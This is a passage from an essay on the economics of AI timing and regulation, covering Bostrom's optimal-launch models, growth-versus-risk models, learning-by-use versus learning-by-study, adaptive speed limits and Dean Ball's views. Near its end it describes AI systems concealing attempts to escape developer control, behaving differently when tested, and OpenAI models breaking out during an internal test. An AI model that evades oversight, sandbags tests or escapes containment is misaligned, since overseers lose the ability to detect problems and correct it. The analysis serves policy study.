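| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| Risk falls by 1% of itself | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
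| By 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| By 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| By 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

In this model, long waits make sense only when the risk is high and safety research is slow but effective. If the research is fast, a short wait is enough, and if it achieves almost nothing, people die during the wait while the risk barely falls.

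The table favors speed because it assumes a high death rate. Bostrom sets m₀ at a constant 1 in 40, or 2.5 percent a year, so that the average person has 40 more years to live. That is over three times the actual rate of 0.75 percent, because most people now alive will die decades from now, in old age. With 0.75 percent, the same formula gives a wait of about 11 years instead of the table's 8 months. Accounting for the aging of today's population would shorten the wait somewhat, but it would still last years.

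Other assumptions change the answer just as much. Suppose launching now has a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, and safety research lowers that risk by 1 percent of its current level each year. In the basic model, it is best to launch now. If people value each future year 3 percent less than the one before, the distant centuries of extra life count for little, and the best wait becomes 29 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, launching now is best again. If people dislike gambling with their lives as much as health economists typically find, the best wait is 4.4 years, and the launch still has a 48 percent chance of killing everyone.

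Bostrom's most practical conclusion, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) quickly and then pause before releasing it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest during that pause, because researchers can study the real system and use it to help them. In one scenario, AGI is five years away, and until then research reduces the risk by 5 percent a year. Once AGI exists, the rate jumps to 70 percent a year for about four months and 25 percent for the following year, before returning to 5 percent. The best pause before release is 9 months if the risk today is 20 percent, 16 months if it is 50 percent and a little over two years if it is 80 percent. If people could also speed up the five years of development, then at a risk of 20 or 50 percent the best plan would be to skip them entirely and pause for 16 months before release.

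The late pause fits Amodei's view that extra time is worth more now that there are capable models to study. But the advice to hurry depends on rates that Bostrom chose without data on how quickly safety research reduces risk. If researchers can't make an existing AGI much safer within a year or so, rushing towards it wastes the time they would have had beforehand. A company or country that has just won a race may also be unwilling to pause.

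Bostrom says that his models do not support any particular policy by themselves. He warns that a pause could move work into secret or military projects or become a permanent ban, and that pausing too early could make people less willing to pause again. He is most comfortable with a leading company using the time it is ahead to take extra precautions, since such a pause ends when a competitor catches up. But he thinks current leads are only a few months.

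### Objections to the paper

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom objects that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. He thinks nobody should launch superintelligence without the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom's analysis strengthens this objection because it shows that the best launch date differs from person to person. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should usually want an earlier launch than young and comfortable people. Averaging these interests hides the conflict between them, which somebody has to settle.

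Haggstrom also doubts that most people would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. In a related comment on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit argued that a count of healthy years of life leaves out people's wishes for their children to be happy and for the world to continue. Bostrom answered that caring about one's children favors waiting but caring about one's parents favors speed. That reply covers living relatives, but not the wish for humanity to continue.

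Another commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argued that, by the same reasoning, any earlier generation that cared only about its own members would have had grounds to risk humanity's survival for a slim chance of immortality, and that people alive now are glad none did. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as a complete guide. He sees it as one view in a "moral parliament", a way of deciding under moral uncertainty in which each plausible view has some influence.

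Some objections concern factual omissions in Bostrom's models, all of which bias the results towards launching early. The models give everyone the extra centuries of life, but an average doesn't show who would receive the treatments. They treat death as the worst outcome, although a small group that controlled superintelligence could do worse things to people than kill them. They also show that cures found without superintelligence would justify a longer wait, but Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely such cures are.

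### Counting people who don't exist yet

Giving future generations even a little weight changes the results substantially. One reader reran the model behind *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assuming people would give up 10 percent of their own life expectancy for the sake of everyone who might live later. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls each year by a tenth of its current level, the best delay grows from 8 months to 11 years, and the risk at launch falls from about 19 percent to 6 percent. The people who made the sacrifice could still expect to live about 1,000 years.

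The break-even rule changes in the same direction. Suppose extinction would also destroy a future worth F times as much as the lives of everyone now alive. Preventing extinction is then worth 1 + F times as much as before, while the people who die during the delay count the same, so the rule becomes

d > m × s × (1 − p) / (1 + F)

With the earlier numbers and F = 9, the delay has to cut the risk by only 0.06 points instead of 0.6. Some philosophers would choose a vastly larger F. In a 2013 paper that Haggstrom quotes, Bostrom valued cutting the risk to humanity's future by one millionth of one percentage point at more than 100 million lives. Fewer people than that die in a year, so by this estimate almost any real gain in safety would justify a year's delay.

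But a delay can also endanger future generations. Superintelligence might protect humanity from other threats, such as engineered viruses, which remain while people wait for it. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, concludes that delay tends to lower the total risk of extinction if the risk from AI is high compared with all the others, and tends to raise it if not. By the same break-even rule, if other causes have a yearly chance b of ending humanity, and safe superintelligence would remove that chance, a year's delay helps humanity survive if d is greater than b × (1 − p). For illustration, if b is 0.1 percent and p is 20 percent, the delay must cut the AI risk by more than 0.08 percentage points. For someone who cares mainly about the long-term future, the drawback of waiting is exposure to other dangers, and deaths from old age hardly affect whether to delay.

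Some people who value the future equally do not accept this argument. *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions* disputes that an AI takeover would leave the future empty. AI systems that replaced humanity might have valuable lives, and a strict utilitarian, who counts welfare no matter whose it is, would have to include them. On that view, F is small unless one cares about human beings in particular. Most people do, and it is far from certain that such systems would have any welfare to count. Still, a large F needs a moral argument as well as a large number of future people.

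### Growth against extinction

Economists have studied the same choice with income in place of lifespan. In a simple model from Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, AI raises growth to 10 percent a year but brings a 1 percent chance of extinction in each year that people use it. A planner decides how long to keep it running. One more year makes people richer by the growth rate g, and it puts their lives at risk by δ, the yearly chance of extinction. The planner should stop when

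v = g / δ

where v is the value of a year of life divided by what a person consumes in a year. With these numbers g / δ is 10. Jones starts v at about 6, based on what people in rich countries pay to reduce their risk of death. As people grow richer, another purchase matters less to them and staying alive matters as much as ever, so v rises until it reaches 10.

How fast v rises depends on risk aversion, which in this model measures how quickly extra income stops adding to welfare. If every doubling of income adds the same amount of welfare (a coefficient of 1), v rises slowly. The planner runs AI for 40 years, income grows 55-fold, and humanity has a one in three chance of dying out in that time. If the coefficient is 2, extra income loses its value faster, so the planner stops after four and a half years, with income up 57 percent and a total extinction risk of about 4 percent. Welfare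 also has a ceiling in that case, so even unlimited income would not justify a one-time extinction risk above one in seven.

Economists often use coefficients between 1 and 3, a range wide enough to include both a planner who gambles with everyone's life and one who barely uses the technology. The difference shrinks if AI also saves lives. Bostrom notes that the planner in Jones's model accepts far more risk when AI reduces death rates. The planner is then trading lives for lives, and longer lives don't lose their value the way extra purchases do. Lost growth is therefore a weak reason to accept a risk of extinction, and lost cures are a stronger one.

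Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended the model so that pausing gives people time to make AI safer. In August 2025 he added a correction because his code had found solutions that were better than similar ones but not the best overall. In the corrected version, pausing is the best choice in some cases.

### Risk per unit of time and risk per advance

In Jones's simple model, people are perfectly safe once they stop using AI. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) think this is the wrong starting point, because existing technologies such as nuclear weapons could already destroy the world, so halting technological progress is dangerous too. They give two reasons why faster progress could make it less likely that a catastrophe ever happens.

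Faster progress means less time at each dangerous stage. Suppose humanity has to pass through ten stages of technology, each with a 1 percent yearly chance of catastrophe, before it reaches a safe one. The total risk is about 18 percent if each stage lasts two years, and about 10 percent if each lasts one.

Faster progress lowers the total risk only if risk builds up with time, as it does when a terrorist could misuse a technology in any year before a defense exists. Risk can also come from each advance itself. If reaching each new stage carries a 1 percent chance of disaster, the total for ten stages is about 10 percent at any speed. If haste makes each stage more dangerous, for example because developers skip tests, the total rises with speed. When the yearly risk is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power k, the total risk over all stages is proportional to speed raised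 to the power k − 1, so faster progress increases the total when k is greater than 1.

| Source of danger | k | Effect of doubling the speed on the summed hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent at each stage | 0 | Halves it |
| Each advance, whatever the speed | 1 | No change |
| Advances that become more dangerous with haste | 2 | Doubles it |

AI involves all three kinds of risk. Criminals can misuse a released model for as long as defenses against it are missing, so this danger grows with time. Building the first system able to deceive its developers is a dangerous step in itself, and more dangerous if the developers have had no time to prepare. People who fear loss of control are mostly worried about the risks in the second and third rows, where the argument for speed fails. Nobody has measured how AI risk divides among the three.

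The second reason is that richer societies are willing to give up more income for safety. Risk may therefore rise at first as technology improves and later fall, as some kinds of pollution have done. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve. With faster growth, people would pay for safety sooner. In a 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the speed of progress that minimizes total risk is usually above zero and may easily be high. Below that speed, faster progress reduces risk as well as making people richer.

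Some evidence suggests that wealth leads to caution. Health takes a growing share of research spending in rich countries, and the cost of complying with major American health, safety and environmental rules has risen sharply since 1970. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument relies on good policy to turn wealth into safety. If competing AI companies ignore much of the risk they create, as the models of Tan and Gan suggest, a richer society may not get the safety it would pay for. According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad also objected that Aschenbrenner's 2020 version of the model ties danger to how much people consume, while the worst risks plausibly come from new technology. Without the link to consumption, the model gives little reason to expect danger to fall as people grow richer.

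*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) calculates how total risk changes when a company stops at one level of AI capability for 12 months while its stock of computing power keeps growing. The pause adds danger from the existing model, which the company keeps for another year, but reduces danger from the later, riskier levels, because the extra computing power lets the company pass through them faster. If it pauses at the start, the wait adds 0.028 to the total hazard and the faster catch-up removes 0.201. Later pauses are less effective because the company spends the extra year with a more dangerous model. From about month 13 onwards, pausing raises the total risk.

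The early pause in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* is close to the opposite of Bostrom's advice to hurry first and pause late. His late pause helps because researchers can learn from the finished system, while the early pause helps because faster progress follows it. Bostrom lists that burst of progress among the ways a pause could backfire. The calculation for the early pause assumes that the danger of each advance rises only in proportion to speed. If it rises faster, catching up quickly could cancel the benefit.

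### Clancy's estimate for science as a whole

The models so far mostly use invented risks. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2023) uses forecasts instead. Matt Clancy, an economist, wrote it at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) to find out whether speeding up science does more good than harm. He studied the danger of engineered pandemics and set AI aside because companies drive its progress, largely outside the academic institutions that most science reforms would affect.

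Matt Clancy combined science's past effects on incomes and health into a single measure of welfare. His preferred estimate is that a dollar spent on research does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Matt Clancy on whether science is good*, he illustrated this with made-up figures. If a billion dollars a year could make the world's $360 billion of research 10 percent more productive, the gain would be worth about $2.5 trillion a year.

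To estimate the harms, Clancy assumed that biology will eventually advance far enough for small groups to design deadly viruses, and that the yearly risk will then jump. Faster science brings cures sooner, but also that jump in risk. The benefits of science outweigh the harms if the new dangers kill fewer than about 0.15 percent of people a year and can't end civilization. That limit is about 12 million deaths a year at today's population, and the forecasts he considers best are well below it.

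Those forecasts come from a tournament in which 170 people debated long-term risks, many of them for dozens of hours. About half were specialists, and the rest were superforecasters, people with strong records on short-range questions. By the end, the median superforecaster gave a 4 percent chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 percent of humanity by 2100, and the median specialist gave about 10 percent. The two groups differed much more over extinction. Clancy calculates that the specialists' answers imply a yearly risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters' answers do.

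Whether speeding up science is worth the risk depends on which group is right. In one version of the model, the specialists' numbers make it a mistake for anyone who thinks the future is worth more than 100 years of the world's present welfare. With the superforecasters' numbers, that threshold is enormously higher. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters. Their records count in their favor, but those records come from questions that were settled within a few years, and nobody has a record of forecasting extinction. The specialists know more biology, though people who already worry about a danger are more likely to make a career of studying it. Both groups gave their answers in 2022, before AI models could outperform virologists on laboratory questions.

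Speeding up the useful parts of science while holding back the dangerous ones would avoid the trade-off between lost benefits and lower risk. The mathematician John von Neumann argued in 1955 that such a separation couldn't last, because useful and harmful techniques lie too close together. He thought military secrets could be kept apart from open science for perhaps five years. Clancy replies that if AI is about to transform society, a few years of separation could be quite valuable, since AI might by then supply defenses against new viruses.

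## Whether to wait and learn before regulating

Nobody knows how likely an AI catastrophe is, and both sides of the dispute treat this uncertainty as a reason to wait. Opponents of early rules would delay regulation because a law written now may address the wrong danger, while supporters of pacing would delay the technology because a system built now may turn out to be dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the choice between acting too early and waiting for conclusive data an "evidence dilemma".

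The arguments for delaying regulation and for delaying adoption both appeal to option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. A legislature that has passed nothing can still choose any law, and a society that hasn't adopted a technology can still turn it down. But keeping one choice open can close the other. While a legislature waits, companies go on releasing models, and nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The better choice depends on which mistake would be harder to undo, and on whether people can learn what they need through time and study or only by using the technology.

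### A two-period example

Suppose AI yields a benefit of 1 in each of two periods if everyone adopts it. There is a 10 percent chance that it is harmful, in which case full adoption also causes a one-time loss of 20. Full adoption is permanent, but people can end a pilot and will do so if it reveals harm. Benefits and losses count equally in both periods.

| Choice in the first period | Arithmetic | Value |
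|---|---|---|
| Adopt fully | 1 + 1 − 0.1 × 20 | 0 |
| Wait, and study reveals the truth | 0 + 0.9 × 1 | 0.9 |
| Wait, and learn nothing | 0 + 0 | 0 |
| Run a 10% pilot, if harm scales with use | 0.1 − 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1 | 0.8 |
| Run a 10% pilot, if any use can cause the whole loss | 0.1 − 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 1 | −1 |

If people can learn the truth by studying the technology, waiting gives up one period's yield but avoids the loss. Waiting is then better than full adoption whenever the chance of harm is above 1 in 19, or about 5 percent. If people can learn the truth only by using the technology, waiting achieves nothing, because in the second period they would face an expected loss of 2 for a gain of 1 and so would never adopt.

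A pilot can avoid this problem only if a small trial does little damage. If any use can cause the whole loss, a pilot is worse than full adoption because it carries the full risk but provides only a tenth of the first period's benefit.

The value of 0.8 also depends on the pilot being certain to reveal the harm. If the pilot misses it, people expand and suffer the other nine tenths of the loss. With these numbers, the pilot is worth running only if it has at least a 53 percent chance of exposing a harmful technology. If it has a 10 percent chance, a pilot that reveals no harm lowers the probability of harm only from 10 percent to 9.1 percent. That isn't enough to justify expanding, so the pilot loses 0.1 on average and doesn't change the decision.

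A period without visible harm can also mislead because a catastrophe may already be under way. *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (Liski and Salanié, 2026) models experiments that trigger a catastrophe only after a random delay. In this model, the best plan can be to stop experimenting and resume later.

### Learning by study

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models how fast an economy should adopt a technology that might cause a disaster. Each sector uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. If a disaster is coming, it happens at a random date and damages the sectors using the new technology, some of which can't switch back. Every year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming.

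A sector should adopt when

A − B > μλη × [B / (ρ − b) + (D − A) / (ρ − a)]

A and B are the sector's yearly output with the new and the old technology, and they grow at rates a and b. D is the yearly damage after a disaster, and ρ is the discount rate. μ is the chance that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector would be unable to switch back. The left side is this year's gain from adopting. The right side is the chance that a disaster arrives this year and the sector can't switch back, multiplied by everything the sector would lose afterwards. If every sector could switch back, η would be zero, and each should adopt the new technology as soon as it produced more than the old one.

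In one illustration, the chance of a disaster starts at 20 percent, and a disaster would take 20 years on average to appear. Half of the sectors would be stuck with the new technology, and the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. Under these assumptions, the technology should take about 40 years to reach every sector if it adds 0.6 percentage points to yearly growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8 points.

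In this model, faster growth in a technology's capabilities can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. The damage grows with those capabilities, and faster growth puts more of the technology's value in the distant future, so a short delay gives up only a small part of that value. This result holds only when the damage is larger than the technology's output. When the damage is smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

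Full adoption takes decades in this illustration largely because a hidden disaster is assumed to take 20 years on average to appear. Twenty years without a disaster then lower its probability only from 20 to about 8 percent. If the average were five years, the same formula would give full adoption after about 21 years instead of about 40. The model also measures benefits as output, so it doesn't count the people who would die waiting for a cure.

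Private firms adopt too early because they apply the same rule as society but replace D with their own losses, which are only part of the damage. They may also adopt in the wrong order across sectors. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-made disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy and profitable for social media platforms. A tax at the same rate for every sector would slow adoption without correcting the order. A government could instead tax each sector at its own rate, or keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. Either policy requires some idea of where the damage would occur.

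### Learning by use

This model's advice depends most on the assumption that society learns about the danger at the same rate whether every sector uses the technology or none does. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption by arguing that people can gradually recognize many misuses before a technology is widespread, although they accept that people might also learn something from early adoption.

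The Toronto economist Joshua Gans (not the Li Gan who modelled racing companies) changed that assumption in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (2025) and showed that the advice can then reverse. In the two-period model of his 2024 manuscript, the chance of getting a warning about a harmful AI equals the share of the economy that adopts it, so nobody learns anything if nobody adopts it.

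Let b be the benefit per period, d the damage per period if AI is harmful, μ the probability that it is, and δ the weight on the second period. A regulator that could learn nothing would adopt if μ was below b/d. If use reveals the harm and adoption is reversible, it should adopt fully whenever

μ < (1 + δ)b / (d + δb)

Suppose the damage is five times the benefit and both periods count equally. The limit on acceptable risk rises from 20 percent to 33 percent, because finding out is worth the risk of one bad period. If adoption is irreversible, the regulator should be more cautious, adopting fully only if the risk is below 11 percent, partly if it is between 11 and about 23 percent, and not at all if it is higher.

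Gans compares each case with a world in which nobody can learn. An optimist here is a regulator that would adopt AI without learning more, and a pessimist is one that wouldn't.

| How people learn | Effect on early adoption if it is reversible | Effect if it is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By use | Faster | Slower for an optimist, faster for some pessimists |
| By study | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

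Learning by use isn't always a reason to adopt AI quickly. When adoption is permanent, learning by use brings optimists and pessimists closer together, and both may want a limited trial. In a newspaper column, Gans (2024) recommended small experiments while people can still contain the damage, and reforms that would make AI adoption easier to reverse.

His assumption suits harms that depend on how people respond. Researchers can test in a laboratory what a social media algorithm shows its users, but not how a whole society behaves after years of using it. Tests work better for drugs and building materials, which behave much the same way in use. According to Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, the practical question is whether anyone can learn about the harms during a pause.

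Some policies combine study with limited use. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a regulator that chooses between allowing a system's immediate release and requiring a test in a closed setting. After a test, the regulator either releases the system or withdraws it. In this model, taxes alone can't achieve the best outcome, because developers differ in how dangerous they think their systems are and the regulator can't observe their beliefs.

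### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

The MIT economists Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for both kinds of learning in *Technology Speed Limits* (2026). In their model, a firm chooses how far to scale up a technology in each period and can never scale back. It learns both by scaling up and by letting time pass. The firm is more willing to take risks than society is, because it bears less of the harm or keeps more of the gain. It also knows at least as much as the regulator, who doesn't know what else the firm has learned or how much risk it wants to take.

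Their solution is an adaptive speed limit. In each period the regulator sets a maximum level for the technology, charges nothing below it and forbids anything above it. To find the limit, the regulator works out how far it would scale the technology if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information.

No other rule guarantees a better result than a speed limit. In the worst case, the firm knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, so no rule can beat the regulator's own best plan. A speed limit always does at least as well as that plan. A firm that goes right up to the limit is following the plan, and a firm that stays below it has either had bad news or wants to learn more before taking an irreversible step. Since the firm is less cautious than society, a step that looks too risky to the firm is also too risky for society. Any extra knowledge the firm has can therefore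 only improve the result.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, if the technology has a finite number of levels, this is the only rule that both has the guarantee and never gives a regulator reason to abandon it later. Their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), found that rules without such a guarantee can perform extremely badly when bad news reaches the firm in a way that keeps the firm mildly optimistic.

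An adaptive limit requires the regulator to measure how far the technology has advanced, enforce a hard cap, and raise the cap when the news is good. When the news is bad, the regulator can stop further scaling but can't undo what the firm has already done. It can adjust the cap only in response to information it has itself, so a company's private assurance that its next model is safe doesn't count until the regulator can check it. A regulator that learns nothing can only follow a timetable fixed at the start, and a law that sets a permanent cap would not be adaptive.

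The guarantee is also limited because its worst case covers what the firm might know and want, but not how dangerous the technology is. The regulator still needs its own estimate of the danger, so two regulators with different estimates would set very different limits. The model has only one firm, no rival country, and a regulator that shares society's goals.

Koh and Sanguanmoo don't claim that governments should limit AI now. They think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause looks premature in hindsight, because stronger models have not done significant harm and building them has taught people a lot. They wrote this in June 2026, shortly before that summer's accidents. A good outcome is also weak evidence that a risk was worth taking. In the two-period example, waiting for the results of a study is the better choice even though full adoption turns out well nine times out of ten.

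### Which harms small failures can reveal

Ordinary product harms, such as bad advice or a biased hiring tool, mostly fit Gans's assumptions. The damage grows with the number of users, it leads to complaints and lawsuits, and the seller can usually correct or withdraw the product. For these harms, it makes more sense to delay the rule than the technology. In separate work on innovation, Gans found that rules that apply after harm occurs, especially legal liability, work better than advance restrictions in many situations.

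Schools are a harder case, and both sides use them as an example. Gans points out that a laboratory can't show how AI will change students' motivation over years. Acemoglu and Lensman reply, in effect, that once schools depend on language models, it may be impossible to remove them even if they harm learning. Both can be true, and together they favor trying the technology in some schools before all of them adopt it.

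Misuse harms vary widely in size, but cyberattacks and fraud cause many small failures from which governments can learn. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates the evidence on them as strong and the number of incidents as rising rapidly. Governments can also learn from near misses, which is already normal practice in other security-critical industries. Under a proposal in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), if an AI system helped a novice design and spread malware, this would weaken the developer's claim that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk.

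An engineered pandemic is closer to the last row of the two-period example. Releasing a model to a tenth of its potential users doesn't make an outbreak a tenth as deadly, because one capable group among those users may be enough to cause it. Waiting for small failures would be reckless here, but researchers can still learn a good deal by studying the risk. For example, they can measure how much a model helps novices with laboratory work without anyone making a dangerous virus. Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption fits this kind of harm best, so the case for testing before release is strong.

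Loss of control is the hardest risk to learn about by either route. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds it only weakly plausible on the evidence so far, and recommends analyzing it separately from misuse because the danger comes from the system itself. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists possible warnings, including an AI that slowly gathers resources and one that tries and fails to do something its developers didn't intend. Developers learned something of this kind from the accidents of 2026, which showed that tests before release had missed reckless behavior.

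But such warnings come from systems that fail visibly. A more capable system that tried to avoid its developers' control might hide its attempts until one succeeded, so a fall in incidents could mean that models had become either safer or better at concealment. The rule that no news is good news, which Acemoglu and Lensman use, as does Gans, may therefore not hold. Restricting the number of customers wouldn't help much, because this danger depends more on how capable a model is than on how many people use it. OpenAI's models, for example, broke out during a test inside the company.

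Studying models has a similar weakness, because some models can behave differently in testing and in use, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. Studying them may also take too long. In the main scenario of *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a company that put all its computing power into safety research would need about 17 months to bring the danger from the most capable model down to roughly 1 percent a month. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, but if it were less than 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy could keep to that limit without delaying development by more than a year.

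A regulator would therefore find it harder to set an adaptive limit for loss of control than for misuse. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* notes that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests advanced AI models, has concentrated on weapons and cyber risks, whereas South Korea's AI Safety Institute has loss of control in its mandate. If CAISI kept to those priorities, a US regulator that relied on it would have little independent evidence about loss of control, and would have to rely on claims from the companies it regulates when adjusting the limit.

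## How early rules go wrong

An adaptive speed limit works only if the regulator keeps adjusting it as evidence comes in. Dean Ball, who was the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, doubts that governments will do this reliably. He made his case against early rules in a September 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. He still put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80 to 90 percent. He thought a model was unlikely to turn on humanity by itself, but he worried about terrorists using AI to start a pandemic and about AI companies growing too powerful for anyone to resist.

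### Ball's argument

Ball starts from how little anyone knows about what AI will become. For example, developers want models that can pick up new skills on the job. They could give a model a working memory of perhaps 50 million words or word fragments, or let it keep changing its weights, the numbers that training produces. Today's methods of oversight would need few changes to handle the larger memory, but a model that rewrote its weights every hour would soon differ from the version anybody had tested. Ball doesn't want a law to assume either outcome. He is equally unsure about the economics of AI, and thinks the companies might end up like water utilities or like Standard Oil.

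Ball also thinks that a rule influences which technology develops next, so a mistaken rule can destroy the remedy for the problem it overlooked. For example, if one company were worth $50 trillion, open-source AI models might be the best way to spread power more widely, but a law written to prevent misuse could already have made them too risky to publish. Ball admits that open models might turn out to be a terrible idea, and because he is uncertain, he favors taking only small steps. He fears that by taking big ones, governments could "in a Shakespearean fashion, bring about the world that we do not want".

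He also expects advanced AI to change how governments work, so he is reluctant to extend old institutions to cover it. He expects interest groups to take over any central regulator and use it for their own purposes. Finally, he thinks laws require more certainty than private decisions. Someone who is 60 or 70 percent sure of a forecast can reasonably bet money on it, but he thinks that isn't enough to justify a law that binds everyone else.

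Ball makes exceptions for well-defined threats. Mathematicians have very good reason to believe that a large quantum computer would break today's encryption, so it made sense to write new encryption standards before such a computer existed. He puts some biosecurity and cybersecurity work in the same category. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, lists transparency rules and whistleblower protections among the measures Ball considers useful in almost any future.

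In the interview, Wiblin objected that a government that waits for clarity may act too late, and that passing a rule early leaves time to find its faults. Ball replied that democratic government is meant to react to events. This doesn't solve the problem of acting too late, even if it describes democracy fairly. If legislatures are too slow to repair a bad law, they may also be too slow to pass a good one in an emergency.

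Legislators who postpone an AI law are choosing to rely on older laws, some of which are badly suited to AI. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, compare old laws stretched to cover new technology with hasty software patches, which make every later change harder. Ball partly agrees that existing rules already cover AI. He expects courts to apply ordinary liability law to AI developers, and he complains about workplace rules that require a human inspector where a drone could do the job.

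### How his position has moved

Ball began criticizing California's SB 1047 in February 2024, the day after its text appeared. He thought its liability provisions were premature and disliked its use of computing power to decide which models it covered. Late amendments reduced his opposition. About a month later, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, and Ball concluded that AI with superhuman ability in programming or mathematics was in sight and that the risks had come closer. In 2025 he supported the bill's successor, SB 53, which analysts for the California State Assembly described as much narrower and based on transparency.

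He thinks waiting a year did little harm, because no catastrophe happened that SB 1047 would have prevented. This is weak evidence, because most precautions against a rare disaster look unnecessary after a single year.

In February 2026 Ball still opposed binding safety standards. He argued in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* that officials could not design good ones and would probably make safety worse, so trusting the companies was the best option. But he wanted independent experts to check whether companies kept their promises. By June he was more specific, proposing in *What Should Be Done* to turn the state transparency laws into a federal law and have private auditors, perhaps licensed by the government, inspect the leading companies. He suggested that governments could make certification compulsory or reward companies that obtained it.

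That month, Ball had seen how officials act when they have no rule to apply. The Trump administration had withdrawn public access to Anthropic's Fable model and had apparently limited OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to a small set of companies. Ball called this de facto licensing and complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a license. He blamed advisers who had spent a year playing down the risks, and regretted not opposing them more forcefully while he worked in the White House. In October he told an audience at Harvard that he expected much of frontier AI governance to "be built in a state of crisis", according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

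Ball now wants institutions in place sooner than he did in 2024, though he still distrusts detailed technical rules. He has also moved to OpenAI, which has a stake in the outcome, but he made his main argument before he took the job. He announced the move in *That Untravell'd World* (Ball, 2026) and promised that nobody at the company would approve his writing in advance.

His worry about lock-in covers four ways a rule can fail. It can aim at the wrong target, go out of date, grow stricter without anyone reviewing the total burden, or end up with an agency that can't apply it well. Each failure has a well-studied example in American regulation.

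### The wrong target: drug approval

In 1961 doctors discovered that thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, had used the existing safety law to keep it off the American market. Congress responded in 1962 with a stricter law. It strengthened the safety rules and also required companies to prove that a new drug works, although the problem with thalidomide had been its safety.

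The economist Sam Peltzman, in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), found that new drugs fell from about 40 a year before the law to about 16 after it, and he blamed the law for the drop. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas tested that explanation in 1978 by comparing the United States with Britain, which had not yet introduced the same requirement. During the 1960s, new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States, but also about threefold in Britain. The law was therefore probably one cause among several.

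The requirement to prove effectiveness also had benefits. When the FDA reviewed about 3,400 products approved under the older law, it found more than 1,000 of them ineffective.

The harm from slow drug approvals was easy to overlook, because an official who approves a good drug two years late rarely faces the scandal that follows approval of a harmful one. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to hire more reviewers, in return for faster decisions. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the quicker approvals had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn as unsafe had taken at most 56,000. But Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved just before the new deadlines went on to have more safety problems.

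An AI law could regulate the wrong thing if it covers models when the danger comes from how a company behaves. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that the law should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face supports part of this argument. It happened during a test inside OpenAI, so rules that applied only when a company released a model would have come too late.

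### Going out of date: environmental review

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which took effect in 1970, makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. In 1981 the White House Council on Environmental Quality told agencies that the full study should take only about a year, even for a large energy project. The council later found that studies finished between 2010 and 2018 took an average of four and a half years. The final reports from the later part of that period averaged 661 pages.

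Supporters of the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) were worried about pollution, highways and dams. Today the law also slows projects meant to reduce pollution. In 2023, Michael Bennon and Devon Wilson of Stanford studied 355 large energy and transport projects and found that opponents had sued over nearly two thirds of the solar projects before construction. Berger and Oehlsen, in *Why We Fund Both Progress and Safety*, use NEPA as an example of a well-intended safety measure that now undermines its own purpose.

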